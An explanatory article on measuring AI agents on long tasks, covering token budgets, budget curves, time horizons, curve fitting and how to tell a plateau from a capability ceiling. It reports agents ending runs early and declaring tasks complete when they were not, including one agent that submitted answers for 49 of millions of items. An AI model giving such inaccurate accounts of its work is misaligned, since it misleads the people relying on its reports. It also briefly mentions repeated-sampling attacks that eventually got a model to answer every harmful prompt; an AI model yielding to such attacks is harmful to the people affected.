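# Token Budgets and Long Tasks: Telling a Plateau from a Capability Ceiling

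## Token budgets, long tasks and the rival explanations of failure

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps. It reads the instructions, runs a command or edits a file, reads the result, and continues until it submits an answer or something stops it. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across 170 tasks, most of them in software, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, and it still holds for much stronger models. The reason for any particular failure is harder to establish. The agent may have used up its allowance of text while still making progress, and would have succeeded with a larger one, or the task may require something the model cannot do at any allowance. Both cases look the same in a pass rate, but they imply quite different things about the model's capability. Researchers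 try to separate them by varying the allowance and measuring how the success rate changes.

### Tokens, runs and test protocols

A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, usually a short word or a piece of a longer one. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and the token budget is the most tokens the agent may use on that run. The count normally covers input, output and the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Input adds up quickly because the model rereads the run's history at every step. An agent with a 50,000-token history uses five million tokens in a hundred steps, even if it writes only a few hundred at each, so a budget of several million can run out quickly.

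A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. Long runs exceed this limit, and the common remedy is compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary so that the agent can continue. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens, about 65% of the smallest context window among their models. A summary can lose a detail that the agent needs later, so changing the compaction rule can change the result even with the same model. Changing the tools, the feedback, the number of permitted submissions or the rule that ends a run can also change the result. The test protocol is everything about a test other than the model. Much of it is in the harness (or scaffold), the program that gives the model its tools and runs the loop.

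The protocol also determines whether extra tokens go to one longer run or to several separate runs. A longer run (serial scaling) gives the agent more room to explore and correct its mistakes, while separate runs (parallel scaling) give it more chances to succeed.

### Task length and the time horizon

A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, pays professionals to attempt its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a thousand one-hour maths problems, which are a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than one long task. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes a new problem.

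These human times are rough. The people METR hires have no prior familiarity with the task, and Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a program's own maintainers to fix the same kind of issue. Measured times are especially scarce for long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them were eight hours or longer, and it had measured human times for only five of those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer.

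From such data METR computes a model's time horizon, the human completion time of tasks on which the model succeeds at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa and colleagues fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, to success against the logarithm of human time. One can write their formula as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the fall. At t = h the chance is one half. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model of early 2025, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon about 15, which implies a β close to 1. The same curve then gives about 9% on a ten-hour task.

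A two-parameter curve cannot fit every pattern of results. In a January note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) cautions that the 20% and 80% horizons are not fully independent of the 50% horizon. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) replaced the linear relation between log time and difficulty with a flexible one and found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. By that estimate, going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

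METR's time horizon formula does not include token use. METR runs each task six times, with a token and time limit on each run, and then checks whether the model had enough tokens. If that check misses a shortage, the measured horizon will reflect the shortage as if it were a lack of ability.

### The budget curve

A budget curve gives the share of runs, or the score, that has succeeded by the time the agent has spent a given number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues build it from the records of finished runs. For run i, let sᵢ be the final credited score: 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise, or the best score reached where the grading is continuous. Let κᵢ be the token count at which the run first reaches that score. Then

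Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

S(t) = (S₁(t) + S₂(t) + … + Sₙ(t)) / n

where n is the number of runs. Suppose four runs first succeed at 1 million tokens, at 4 million, at 9 million and never. The curve stands at zero until 1 million, steps up to 25%, then to 50% at 4 million and 75% at 9 million, and stays there.

A curve built this way cannot fall, because a run that reaches the right answer still counts as a success if it later switches to a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored runs that received no feedback by their first or last submission, solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. The curve also leaves out partial progress, because a run with a graded score counts as zero until it reaches its best score.

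Researchers usually plot tokens on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. Budgets range from tens of thousands of tokens to a hundred million, and a linear axis would crowd all but the largest budgets against the left edge. If a score rises by the same number of points with every tenfold increase in tokens, it forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis it bends and seems to level off.

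McFadyen and colleagues therefore measure flatness. They take the rise in score between half the maximum budget and the maximum, and divide it by log₁₀(2), about 0.30, to get percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. They describe anything under 1 point as weak remaining growth. With 100 tasks and five runs each, that threshold equals one and a half extra successes over the final doubling, so a couple of successes there can decide whether a curve counts as flat.

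Researchers can also obtain the curve in two ways. They can read it off runs that all had the largest budget, as McFadyen and colleagues do, or launch new runs at each budget. METR warns in a July 2026 note on capability metrics that the results are comparable only if a run depends on its past and not on expectations about the future. Someone with a week to work plans differently from someone with a day, but it remains unclear how large this effect is for agents.

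### Four explanations for one pass rate

In a hypothetical evaluation, an agent must move a company's billing program to a new database without changing any invoices. The task would take an engineer about ten hours. The evaluator prepares a hundred versions, each with a different company's code, and gives the agent one run at each with a budget of 3 million tokens. The agent passes 22 of them, and the evaluator then considers raising the budget to 30 million.

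Budget exhaustion means that an agent failed because it ran out of tokens on a task it would have solved with more. If this explains the other 78 runs, their logs should end in the middle of useful work, and most of the runs should pass with a budget of 30 million tokens. The runs are censored, because each shows only that success would have needed more than 3 million tokens, if it was possible at all. Exhaustion should be most common on long tasks. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), plots the fewest tokens with which any agent solved a task against the time the task takes a human. The relation is a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a human ten times as long needs about five to ten times the tokens, and a fixed budget runs out on the longest tasks first. However, the plot can include only tasks that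 some agent solved, so it gives reason to suspect exhaustion on an unsolved long task but cannot confirm it.

Compounding errors can make an agent fail a long task even when it has plenty of tokens. Suppose the billing task has 50 points at which the agent can make a mistake it never repairs, with a 3% chance at each. Its chance of success is 0.97⁵⁰, or 22%. A one-hour job with five such points would succeed 86% of the time, even though its steps are no easier. A tenfold budget does little for a run that has already handed in corrupted invoices, but it helps if the agent spends the extra tokens on checking its work. Halving the error rate to 1.5% would raise the success rate to 47%. Ten separate runs of 3 million tokens would do better still, because at least one would pass on about 91% of the versions, provided that a reliable test can pick out the good run.

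That arithmetic assumes that mistakes are independent and occur at a constant rate. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats this assumption as a useful null model rather than an established law, partly because failures cluster at particular stages of a run. It also describes signs of strain before the failure itself. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that success falls faster than a constant rate implies because agents struggle to detect and undo early errors. Failure also depends on more than the number of steps. According to *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), agents acting in physical settings can break down after a few actions, while web agents hold up over a similar number. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and that in 88% of those runs no agent acted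 on it. More tokens would give such an agent time to look again but would not guarantee that it did.

Early stopping means that the agent chooses to end its run with budget left. In the billing example, the 78 runs might each end after about a million tokens with a message that the work is complete. Raising the cap would then change nothing, because the runs never reached it, but a harness that refuses the stop and tells the agent to continue might change the results considerably. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 665 runs on research-engineering tasks with budgets set in hours. In 66% of them, the agent stopped early, at a median of 32% of the time allowed. Runs of the same model on the same task that had reached a similar score and kept working gained a further 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline. An agent's decision to stop is therefore poor evidence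 that it could not have improved further.

In an extreme case from *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), an agent read the first part of a data file, ignored a notice explaining how to read on, and concluded that the file held 49 items when it held millions. It submitted 49 answers and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens unused. Other runs in the study reached the token cap, and some improved substantially once the researchers let them continue.

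The remaining possibility is a ceiling, a success rate that the same model under the same test protocol would not exceed with any larger budget. Perhaps 78 of the companies round their invoices by a rule buried in compiled code that the model cannot work out. Success would then stay at 22% whether the model gets one run of 30 million tokens or ten runs of 3 million. The other 78% would be the never-solved fraction, the share that would fail at any budget.

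| Explanation | The 78 failed runs at 3 million tokens | Passes with one run of 30 million | Versions passed at least once in ten runs of 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget exhaustion | Hit the cap while still gaining | Most of the 100 | Few more than 22, if the versions differ mainly in the tokens they need |
| Compounding error | Contain an unrepaired mistake | 22, or about 47 if checking halves the error rate | About 91 |
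| Early stopping | End at about 1 million tokens by the agent's choice | 22, unless the harness refuses the stop | More than 22, if the agent sometimes keeps working |
| Ceiling | Any of the above | 22 | 22 |

The log of a single run may not reveal the ceiling in the last row, because an agent facing a step it cannot do may keep trying until the tokens run out, submit something wrong or give up. Repeated runs help more, though the results tend to be mixed. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon at the time, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The mixed results are consistent with chance errors. The third that always failed could reflect a missing ability, a short budget or bad luck, since an agent with a one-in-ten chance of success on a task will fail six times in a row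 more than half the time.

### From a plateau to a ceiling

Evaluators mostly want a single number from the curve, and METR's July note lists several. The simplest is the score at a fixed expenditure, which can be measured in tokens, time or money. Another is the expenditure needed to reach a fixed score. Where scores keep rising, the slope may be more informative. If the curve is straight on a logarithmic token axis, the slope is the number of points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. If it is straight with both axes logarithmic, the slope is the percentage change in score per percentage change in expenditure. An expenditure-adjusted score is the score minus the value of what the agent spent.

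Other metrics in the note compare the agent with a human curve. The time horizon is based on whether the agent matches a human result on each task, and a continuous version measures how long a person would need to earn the agent's score. The "expenditure horizon" is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a person given the same money. Two other metrics are the most money the agent can save and the ratio of human to agent cost at a fixed score.

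The most relevant option here is the "score at practical plateau", the score where the slope drops below a chosen value. METR's note gives the example of Kwa and colleagues, who set token limits high enough for success rates to level off. The note adds that this score is not well defined if the curve never plateaus. An evaluator who reports one anyway is reporting the score at the budget where the test ended.

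Even a well-defined plateau shows only that more tokens added little over the range tested. Calling it a ceiling is an inference about budgets that nobody has tried. Compounding error and early stopping can both hold the billing curve at 22% between 3 and 30 million tokens, and so can exhaustion if the remaining versions all need 50 million. McFadyen and colleagues note that turn caps and time limits can also flatten a curve, and their own protocol shows how a stopping rule might do the same. In their medical test without feedback, every run ended because the agent kept repeating its answer, before it had used its 10 million tokens, so a higher token cap could not have changed the result.

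A ceiling likewise applies only to a model under a particular test protocol, so one sweep of budgets cannot establish an absolute limit. If the evaluator of the billing task adds a decompiler, which turns compiled code back into readable code, the model may find the rounding rule and pass most of the 78 versions. The 22% ceiling would still have been real for the model without the decompiler.

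## How success accumulates as an agent spends tokens

A benchmark's budget curve averages the curves of its tasks, and it may not have the same shape as any of them. So it is easier to start with a single task that an agent attempts many times.

### The curve of a single task

Let T be the number of tokens a run spends before it first succeeds. T differs between runs of the same model on the same task because the model picks its words partly at random. One run tries the right repair first, and another tries it fifth. Some runs never succeed. Let u be their share (the never-solved fraction), and let F(t) be the share of the remaining runs that have succeeded by t tokens. The task's budget curve is then

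S(t) = (1 − u) F(t)

Suppose 40% of runs never succeed and the other 60% need between 3 and 5 million tokens. The curve stays at zero up to 3 million, climbs to 60% by 5 million and remains there. F determines where and how steeply the curve rises, and u determines the level at which it stops. If the model cannot do the task, u is 1 and the curve stays at zero. Otherwise, u is the share of runs in which the agent gave up or made a mistake it could not repair, such as deleting a file it needed.

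Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, fitted an equation of this form to language models that answered reasoning questions under a cap of g generated tokens:

accuracy = p_max · g^κ / (g^κ + g₀^κ)

p_max is the accuracy with unlimited room and κ the steepness. The fraction has the form of a distribution function. Nguyen and colleagues interpret it as the chance that a solution fits within g tokens, which makes g₀ the median length of a solution. Accuracy was near zero below the length a solution needs, rose sharply around it and then levelled off. On held-out data, S-shaped functions predicted accuracy better than a power law that gains most from the first tokens. The fit describes an average over a set of questions, though, so it does not reveal how steep the curve of any one question is.

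The single-task equation also accounts for a pattern in the cost per success. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports joint work with the security company Irregular, divides the cost of all runs by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, this figure fell as the budget grew and later rose again. To see why, suppose that successful runs all need exactly 4 million tokens and that the 40% of runs that never succeed continue to the cap. With a cap below 4 million, no run succeeds, so the figure is undefined. With a cap of 5 million, the runs use about 7.3 million tokens per success. With a cap of 50 million, they use about 37 million per success, because the failed runs last ten times as long.

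A success curve computed from finished runs may not match one from agents that are told each token budget. *OpenRUA* (2026) gives the same caution about its tests of language-model agents that control robots.

### Many separate runs

The simplest way to spend more tokens is to start again. Suppose each run has a fixed size and succeeds with probability p. All k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

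1 − (1 − p)^k

If each run succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This reaches 10% at k = ln 0.9 / ln(1 − p) and 90% at k = ln 0.1 / ln(1 − p). The ratio of the two is ln 0.1 / ln 0.9, or about 22, whatever the value of p. If each run succeeds 1% of the time, the agent needs about 10 runs for a 10% chance and 229 for a 90% chance.

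On a logarithmic axis, every small value of p therefore gives the same gradual S-shaped curve, shifted further left for higher p. The curve has no ceiling below 100% unless p is exactly zero, since even a one-in-a-million chance produces a success after enough runs.

### One continuous run

In a long run, unlike a series of restarts, the agent can keep what it has already achieved. Suppose a task has several stages, and the agent works on each by trial and error, with a constant chance per token of completing it. With one stage, going from a 10% to a 90% chance of success takes 22 times the tokens, the same as with separate runs. With two equal stages it takes about 7 times, with ten about 2.3 times, and with fifty about 1.4 times. With more stages, the quick and slow ones offset each other more, so the total number of tokens needed varies less relative to its size.

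This distinction is central to *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell et al., ICML 2026). The paper finds that, for an individual task, the logarithm of the tokens needed for success varies little between runs, so serial scaling produces a much steeper curve than parallel scaling. It approximates each task's curve with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, and models the agent's progress as a random walk.

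One can write a sigmoid in log tokens as

F(t) = 1 / (1 + (m / t)^b)

where m is the budget at which half of the eventual successes have occurred and b is the steepness. This is the function that Nguyen and colleagues used, in different notation. Going from 10% to 90% of its final height takes 81^(1/b) times the tokens. With b = 5 that is a factor of 2.4. A b of about 1.4 gives the factor of 22 for separate runs.

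A random walk adds setbacks to the picture of stages. In a textbook version, each step takes the agent one unit forward with probability q and one unit back otherwise, and the run succeeds once the agent is 50 units ahead of its start. With q = 0.6, the agent gains 0.2 units per step on average, so it needs about 250 steps. It takes only a little over twice as many steps for 90% of runs to finish as for 10%.

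In the same walk, some runs may also never solve the task. At q = 0.52 the average rises to 1,250 steps but every run eventually finishes, while at q = 0.48 only about 2% of runs ever do. A small change in how often the agent loses ground can therefore determine whether a task just needs a larger budget or most runs will never complete it. This might partly explain why newer models make better use of large budgets. According to AISI, many earlier models levelled off quickly because they struggled to keep track of their work and recover from failures, whereas frontier models since November 2025 can productively use 10 to 50 times the typical budget on cyber tasks.

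A separate line of theory also predicts steep curves. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) models reasoning as a random search through the skills a task requires. In its numerical results, success goes from almost certain failure to almost certain success over a narrow range of budgets on a logarithmic scale, both for a single chain of reasoning and for a branching search. Because these results come from a model, they support the mechanism but don't establish how wide that range is for real agents.

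### Dividing a fixed budget

An evaluator with t tokens can give them all to one run or divide them among k runs. Division gives a success rate of

1 − (1 − S(t / k))^k

Suppose that successful runs need 1.5 million tokens and that 40% of runs never succeed, however many tokens they get. A single run of 10 million tokens succeeds 60% of the time. Splitting the same budget into five runs of 2 million raises the chance of at least one success to 99%. Ten runs of 1 million all fail, because each stops before reaching 1.5 million. Splitting the budget protects against runs that go wrong, but only if each run gets enough tokens to finish.

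McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with ten at the same total budget, averaging over six models. Their results follow this pattern.

| Benchmark | Total budget (tokens) | Success with one run | Success with ten runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 10 million | 50% | 78% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 5 million | 42% | 61% | About 219,000 |
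| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 30 million | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 10 million | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million |

On the two question-answering benchmarks, ten runs pull ahead of one early because even a short run can produce a complete answer. On the other three, where the agent works with files and programs, ten runs overtake one only near the largest budget. The FrontierMath difference is too small to mean much, since that test had only twelve tasks. The figures for ten runs count a task as solved if any run solves it.

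The gain from dividing the budget was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten runs than with one. Based on the formula, this could be because a model that already completes most of its runs on the tasks it can do gains little from extra runs, while shortening the runs makes each one less likely to succeed.

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of day-long tasks from ByteDance Seed, compared continuous work with repeated restarts, measuring the budget in hours. Opus 4.8 worked on 17 tasks, either in one continuous 12-hour run or in six fresh two-hour runs with only the best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points out of 100, and the restarts averaged 36.1. Both arrangements gave the agent the same total time to find a good result by chance, so the difference has to come from what the agent retained.

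### Why steep curves average to a straight line

A task's threshold is the budget at which its success curve rises. If these curves are steep, a benchmark's score at a given budget is the share of tasks whose thresholds lie below that budget. For example, if 100 tasks have thresholds spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁴ to 10⁹ tokens, each tenfold increase in budget adds 20 solved tasks. The score is 40% at 1 million tokens, 60% at 10 million and 80% at 100 million. Plotted against the logarithm of the budget, the benchmark's curve is a straight line that gains 20 points per tenfold increase, or about 6 per doubling, although no single task improves this steadily. If each task's curve instead rises over a factor of two or three in budget, the individual steps blur and the ends of the line become rounded.

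Real evaluations show roughly this pattern. On its cyber tasks, AISI found that every doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points. AISI attributes the smooth rise to the relation between tokens and human time, because each larger budget lets the agent complete more of the longer tasks. If a benchmark's tasks are spread evenly over the logarithm of human time, and human time and tokens are related by a power law, the tasks' token thresholds will be spread evenly over the logarithm of tokens. The slope therefore depends partly on which tasks the benchmark's designers chose, and adding a batch of week-long tasks would change the line even if the model stayed the same.

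A straight line does not show that a larger budget would solve any particular task. Suppose a second benchmark has 60 tasks with thresholds spread evenly from 10,000 to 10 million tokens, and 40 that the model cannot solve at any budget. Its curve matches the first benchmark's exactly up to 10 million tokens, but the next tenfold increase adds 20 points in the first benchmark and nothing in the second. Even if the line continues, it gives only the number of new successes. In the first benchmark, 20 of the 40 tasks still unsolved at 10 million tokens will be solved by 100 million, but the average does not show which ones.

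The line also doesn't show that the tasks have steep curves. A hundred identical tasks, each with a chance of success that rises by 20 points per tenfold increase in budget, would produce the same line. Running each task five times can distinguish these cases. At the budget where the average success rate is 50%, most tasks with steep curves will pass all five runs or fail all five. If the tasks were identical, each would have an even chance of passing each run, and only about 6% would be expected to pass all five or fail all five.

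### An earlier version of the problem

Researchers had already met a smooth average of this kind in work on separate runs. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, took up to 10,000 answers from a model for each problem in mathematics and programming. They measured coverage, the fraction of problems for which at least one answer was right. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, an open model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one run to 56% with 250. For most models and tasks, coverage c followed a law that one can write as

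c ≈ exp(−a k^(−b))

where k is the number of answers per problem and a and b are positive constants. In many cases this was close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The fit was poorer on a set of formal mathematics problems.

The law implies that coverage approaches 100% as k grows. Brown and colleagues note that this must hold for any model that gives every possible text some chance of appearing, but in practice that chance can be too small to matter. The Pythia models, an older open family, solved none of the competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts at each. For any one problem, that result is consistent with a success rate of zero or of one in 5,000.

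Coverage also matches the actual success rate only if someone can pick out the right answer. On a set of maths word problems, a small Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 answers to 98.4% with 10,000. When majority voting or a learned scoring model chose the answer, the largest improvement in success rate over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Yet under the law, the shortfall in the average success rate across problems shrinks only as a power of k, which is much slower. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) resolved this puzzle and confirmed that individual problems do follow the exponential, using 128 maths problems and 159 prompts designed to make models produce harmful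 content.

Schaeffer and colleagues traced the slow improvement in the average success rate to problems with a very low success rate per attempt, p. After k attempts, the problems that remain unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/k. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share with p below 1/k is proportional to k^(−b), which gives the power law. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the power law implies this density near zero and vice versa.

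Suppose b = 0.1 and the density is proportional to p^(−0.9) between 0 and 1. Coverage is 25% after 10 attempts, 40% after 100, 52% after 1,000 and 62% after 10,000. The gain from each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks so slowly that a noisy plot over two or three powers of ten would look like a straight line.

One exception supports the explanation. Attacks on a version of Llama 3 succeeded for every harmful prompt within the permitted number of attempts, so none of the prompts were nearly impossible, and the average success rate rose faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers help create the usual pattern by choosing problems that vary widely in difficulty.

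They also used the explanation to forecast success at larger k, by estimating the distribution of p across problems rather than extending the average curve. In tests on synthetic data, this cut the relative error in the exponent b by about a factor of ten. The method still depends on an assumption about how p varies among the problems with no successes so far, because the data give only the number of such problems.

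### Straight lines and S-curves

A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot rise in a straight line forever. The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight, so a straight line and an S-curve may both fit over a limited range of budgets. *EdgeBench* has enough data to show the bend. It gave five models three 12-hour runs on each of 134 tasks and recorded the best score so far against elapsed time. On single tasks, progress ranged from steady small gains to long plateaus with sudden jumps. The average over tasks was smooth, and the error of the fitted curve fell steadily as more tasks were included.

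A sigmoid in log time fitted these averages with a typical error of 0.39 points out of 100, compared with 0.72 for a straight line. The sigmoid has three parameters and the line has two, which gives the sigmoid some advantage, but the bend is also visible in the scores. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points when its time doubled from two hours to four, and 3.2 when it doubled from six to twelve. Other S-shaped functions fitted almost as well, with errors of about 0.40, so the data support an S-shape but not a specific formula.

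*EdgeBench* also tested whether the sigmoid could forecast later scores. Fits to the first 6.5 hours predicted the scores up to 12 hours with a typical error below one point for every model. However, 12 hours is less than double 6.5, and the average score changes slowly by then.

Its explanation differs from the one based on spread-out thresholds. It treats a task as a network of small parts, each worth some of the score, in which parts the agent has completed help it to complete their neighbours. Progress then depends on both the share completed, x, and the share left:

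dx / d(log t) = β x (1 − x)

The solution is a sigmoid in log time. The logarithm comes from assuming that each further level of difficulty multiplies the amount the agent has to search through. The average over tasks follows the same sigmoid only if the midpoints of the tasks' curves are also close together. The threshold explanation of a straight line instead requires midpoints spread over several powers of ten. Either arrangement can produce a smooth average, so telling them apart requires the curves of individual tasks.

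Model training provides a parallel. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) tracked a model's error on individual tokens of text. The error on each token typically stayed high, dropped within a short stretch of training and then levelled off. Different tokens had their drops at different stages, so the overall error could decline smoothly even though the individual errors did not.

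### What cheap runs can predict

If each task has its own steep curve, an evaluator might be able to estimate the curves from small budgets and avoid running large ones. Jorgensen and colleagues investigated this with two agent evaluations. The full evaluation requires five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run. That is 535 runs, which would use almost 27 billion tokens if every run used its whole budget.

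They found that 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens each were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. Together, those runs use at most 20 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the full amount. They used a Bayesian fit, which starts with a range of plausible curves and narrows it using the data. Failed runs also help narrow the range, because reaching 1 million tokens without success makes the faster-rising curves less plausible.

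A few short runs can be enough to tell two generations of models apart because the difference between them shows up across many tasks. If one model succeeds in 30% of short runs and its successor in 70%, the evaluator would expect 6 successes out of 20 from the first and 14 from the second, a gap that chance would seldom produce. Estimating the score either model would reach at 50 million tokens is much harder than telling them apart.

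Predictions about particular tasks were less successful. Jorgensen and colleagues report that new models solve tasks that earlier models could not, but that it is hard to predict which ones. A new model may lower a task's threshold or its never-solved fraction, and the changes may differ between tasks. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, although they do better on average.

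McFadyen and colleagues separate these changes by measuring reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the proportion of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. On those tasks, reliability is the share of runs that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a success takes. Newer models improved in reach on all six benchmarks but in efficiency on only four. If newer models were only more efficient, an evaluator could get their curves by shifting an old model's curves to the left. But greater reach adds tasks for which the old model has no rising curve to shift. In its July note, METR (2026) similarly sees some reason to think that new models can reach certain scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any budget.

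Jorgensen and colleagues therefore recommend runs with small token budgets to complement those with large ones. They conclude that evaluators will have to keep giving a new model longer runs to find out what it can do.

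## When a fitted curve can reveal a ceiling

To predict scores at budgets larger than any tested, an evaluator has to fit a curve to the measured scores and extend it. Several functions often fit the same scores about equally well but can give very different estimates of where success will stop rising.

### Four functions and their limits

The table lists four simple formulas for the success rate S at token budget t. L is the upper limit, and the fit estimates it along with the other constants.

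| Function | Formula | What it assumes about larger budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in log tokens | S = a + c log₁₀ t | Every tenfold increase adds c points, without end |
| Saturating exponential | S = L (1 − e^(−t/τ)) | Almost nothing is left to gain once t is a few times τ |
| Saturating power law | S = L − A t^(−α) | Each tenfold increase adds a fixed fraction of the previous gain |
| Sigmoid in log tokens | S = L / (1 + (m/t)^b) | Gains shrink after m in the same way as they grew before it |

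The saturating exponential reaches 63% of its limit L at τ tokens, 95% at 3τ and 99.8% at 6τ. The fitted limit therefore tends to be only a little above the highest measured scores.

With the saturating power law, the limit depends on how fast the gains shrink. If the first tenfold increase in budget adds g points to a score of S₁, and each later one adds r times the previous gain, then the limit is L = S₁ + g / (1 − r). Scores of 10%, 20% and 28% at three budgets, each ten times the last, give r = 0.8 and a limit of 60%. If the third score is 26%, the limit drops to 35%, and if it is 30%, there is no limit. With 100 runs per budget, chance could easily move the third score by two points.

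The sigmoid is symmetrical on a logarithmic axis and reaches half of L at its steepest point, m. An evaluator whose data stop before m therefore has little information about L.

Any fit that includes L will return a value for it, whether or not a ceiling exists. Nguyen and colleagues required all their candidate functions to level off. Besides the sigmoid, they tried isotonic regression, which assumes only that accuracy never falls as the cap rises. It was much worse than the sigmoid at predicting a score left out of the fit, but competitive beyond the tested range. Isotonic regression carries the last score forward, so accuracy had probably almost levelled off by the end of that range.

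### Three curves through the same scores

Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of runs at 100,000 tokens, 20% at 1 million and 30% at 10 million. A sigmoid with L = 40%, m = 1 million and b = 0.48 passes through all three points. So does a straight line, if tokens are plotted on a log scale. A sigmoid with L = 100% misses by less than 1.5 percentage points.

| Curve | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
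|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, L = 40% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 36% | 39% |
| Straight line | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Sigmoid, L = 100% | 10.4% | 18.6% | 31.0% | 47% | 63% |

With 100 runs per budget, the standard error of a success rate p is √(p(1 − p)/100), or 3.0 points at 10%, 4.0 at 20% and 4.6 at 30%. The data are therefore too noisy to distinguish the three curves, and a reported ceiling of 40% would come from the evaluator's choice of function. A saturating exponential fits worse, because most of its rise must occur within a factor of about 20 in budget. Its closest fit gives 4% at 100,000 tokens and levels off at 29%.

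More runs or larger budgets could distinguish these curves. The next table assumes that the sigmoid with L = 40% is the true curve. It gives roughly how many runs an evaluator would need at each budget for an 80% chance of rejecting each alternative at the 5% significance level, after refitting that alternative to all the data.

| Budgets tested | Runs per budget to reject the sigmoid with L = 100% | Runs per budget to reject the line |
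|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 10 million (three budgets) | 4,300 | No number is enough |
| The same, plus 100 million | 700 | 3,200 |
| The same, plus 100 million and 1 billion | 250 | 560 |

No number of runs at the original budgets can separate the line from the 40% sigmoid, because both pass through the same points. Adding budgets in between would hardly help, since the two curves are never more than 0.4 points apart between 100,000 and 10 million tokens. Even the 4,300 runs in the first row would be weak evidence for a ceiling, because they would detect a misfit of about 1.4 points, which a slightly different S-shaped curve with the same 100% limit might remove.

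Larger budgets widen the gap between the predictions, but they are expensive. The 560 runs at each of five budgets could use over 600 billion tokens. These figures are also valid only if the runs are independent. Five runs on each of 20 tasks provide less information about a benchmark than one run on each of 100 tasks.

Small samples also affect formal tests for a plateau. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) computes a lower confidence bound for the gain from each budget to the next and places the plateau after the last gain whose bound is above zero. In the example, the gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens is 10 points, with a standard error of 6.1 if the runs are independent. The one-sided 95% lower bound is then just below zero, so the rule would place the plateau at 1 million tokens even though the next tenfold increase added as much as the one before. Testing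 the same tasks at every budget, as the paper does, usually narrows the interval, but with too few tasks the rule can still report a plateau while scores are improving.

### A published limit

In *PACE*, Huang, Ying and colleagues (2026) fitted a saturating exponential to real scores. Their system lets a language model plan a simulated kitchen robot's next action while the robot carries out the current one. They varied the number of reasoning tokens allowed per action and ran 100 task instances at each setting.

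| Reasoning tokens per action | 30 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 450 | 600 | 900 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0% | 2% | 6% | 8% | 5% | 10% | 8% | 8% | 14% |

The fit gave a limit of about 14 to 16%. The highest measured score, 14%, came at the largest budget, and the two budgets before it gave only 8%. The limit therefore depends heavily on that 14% score, whose 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 22%.

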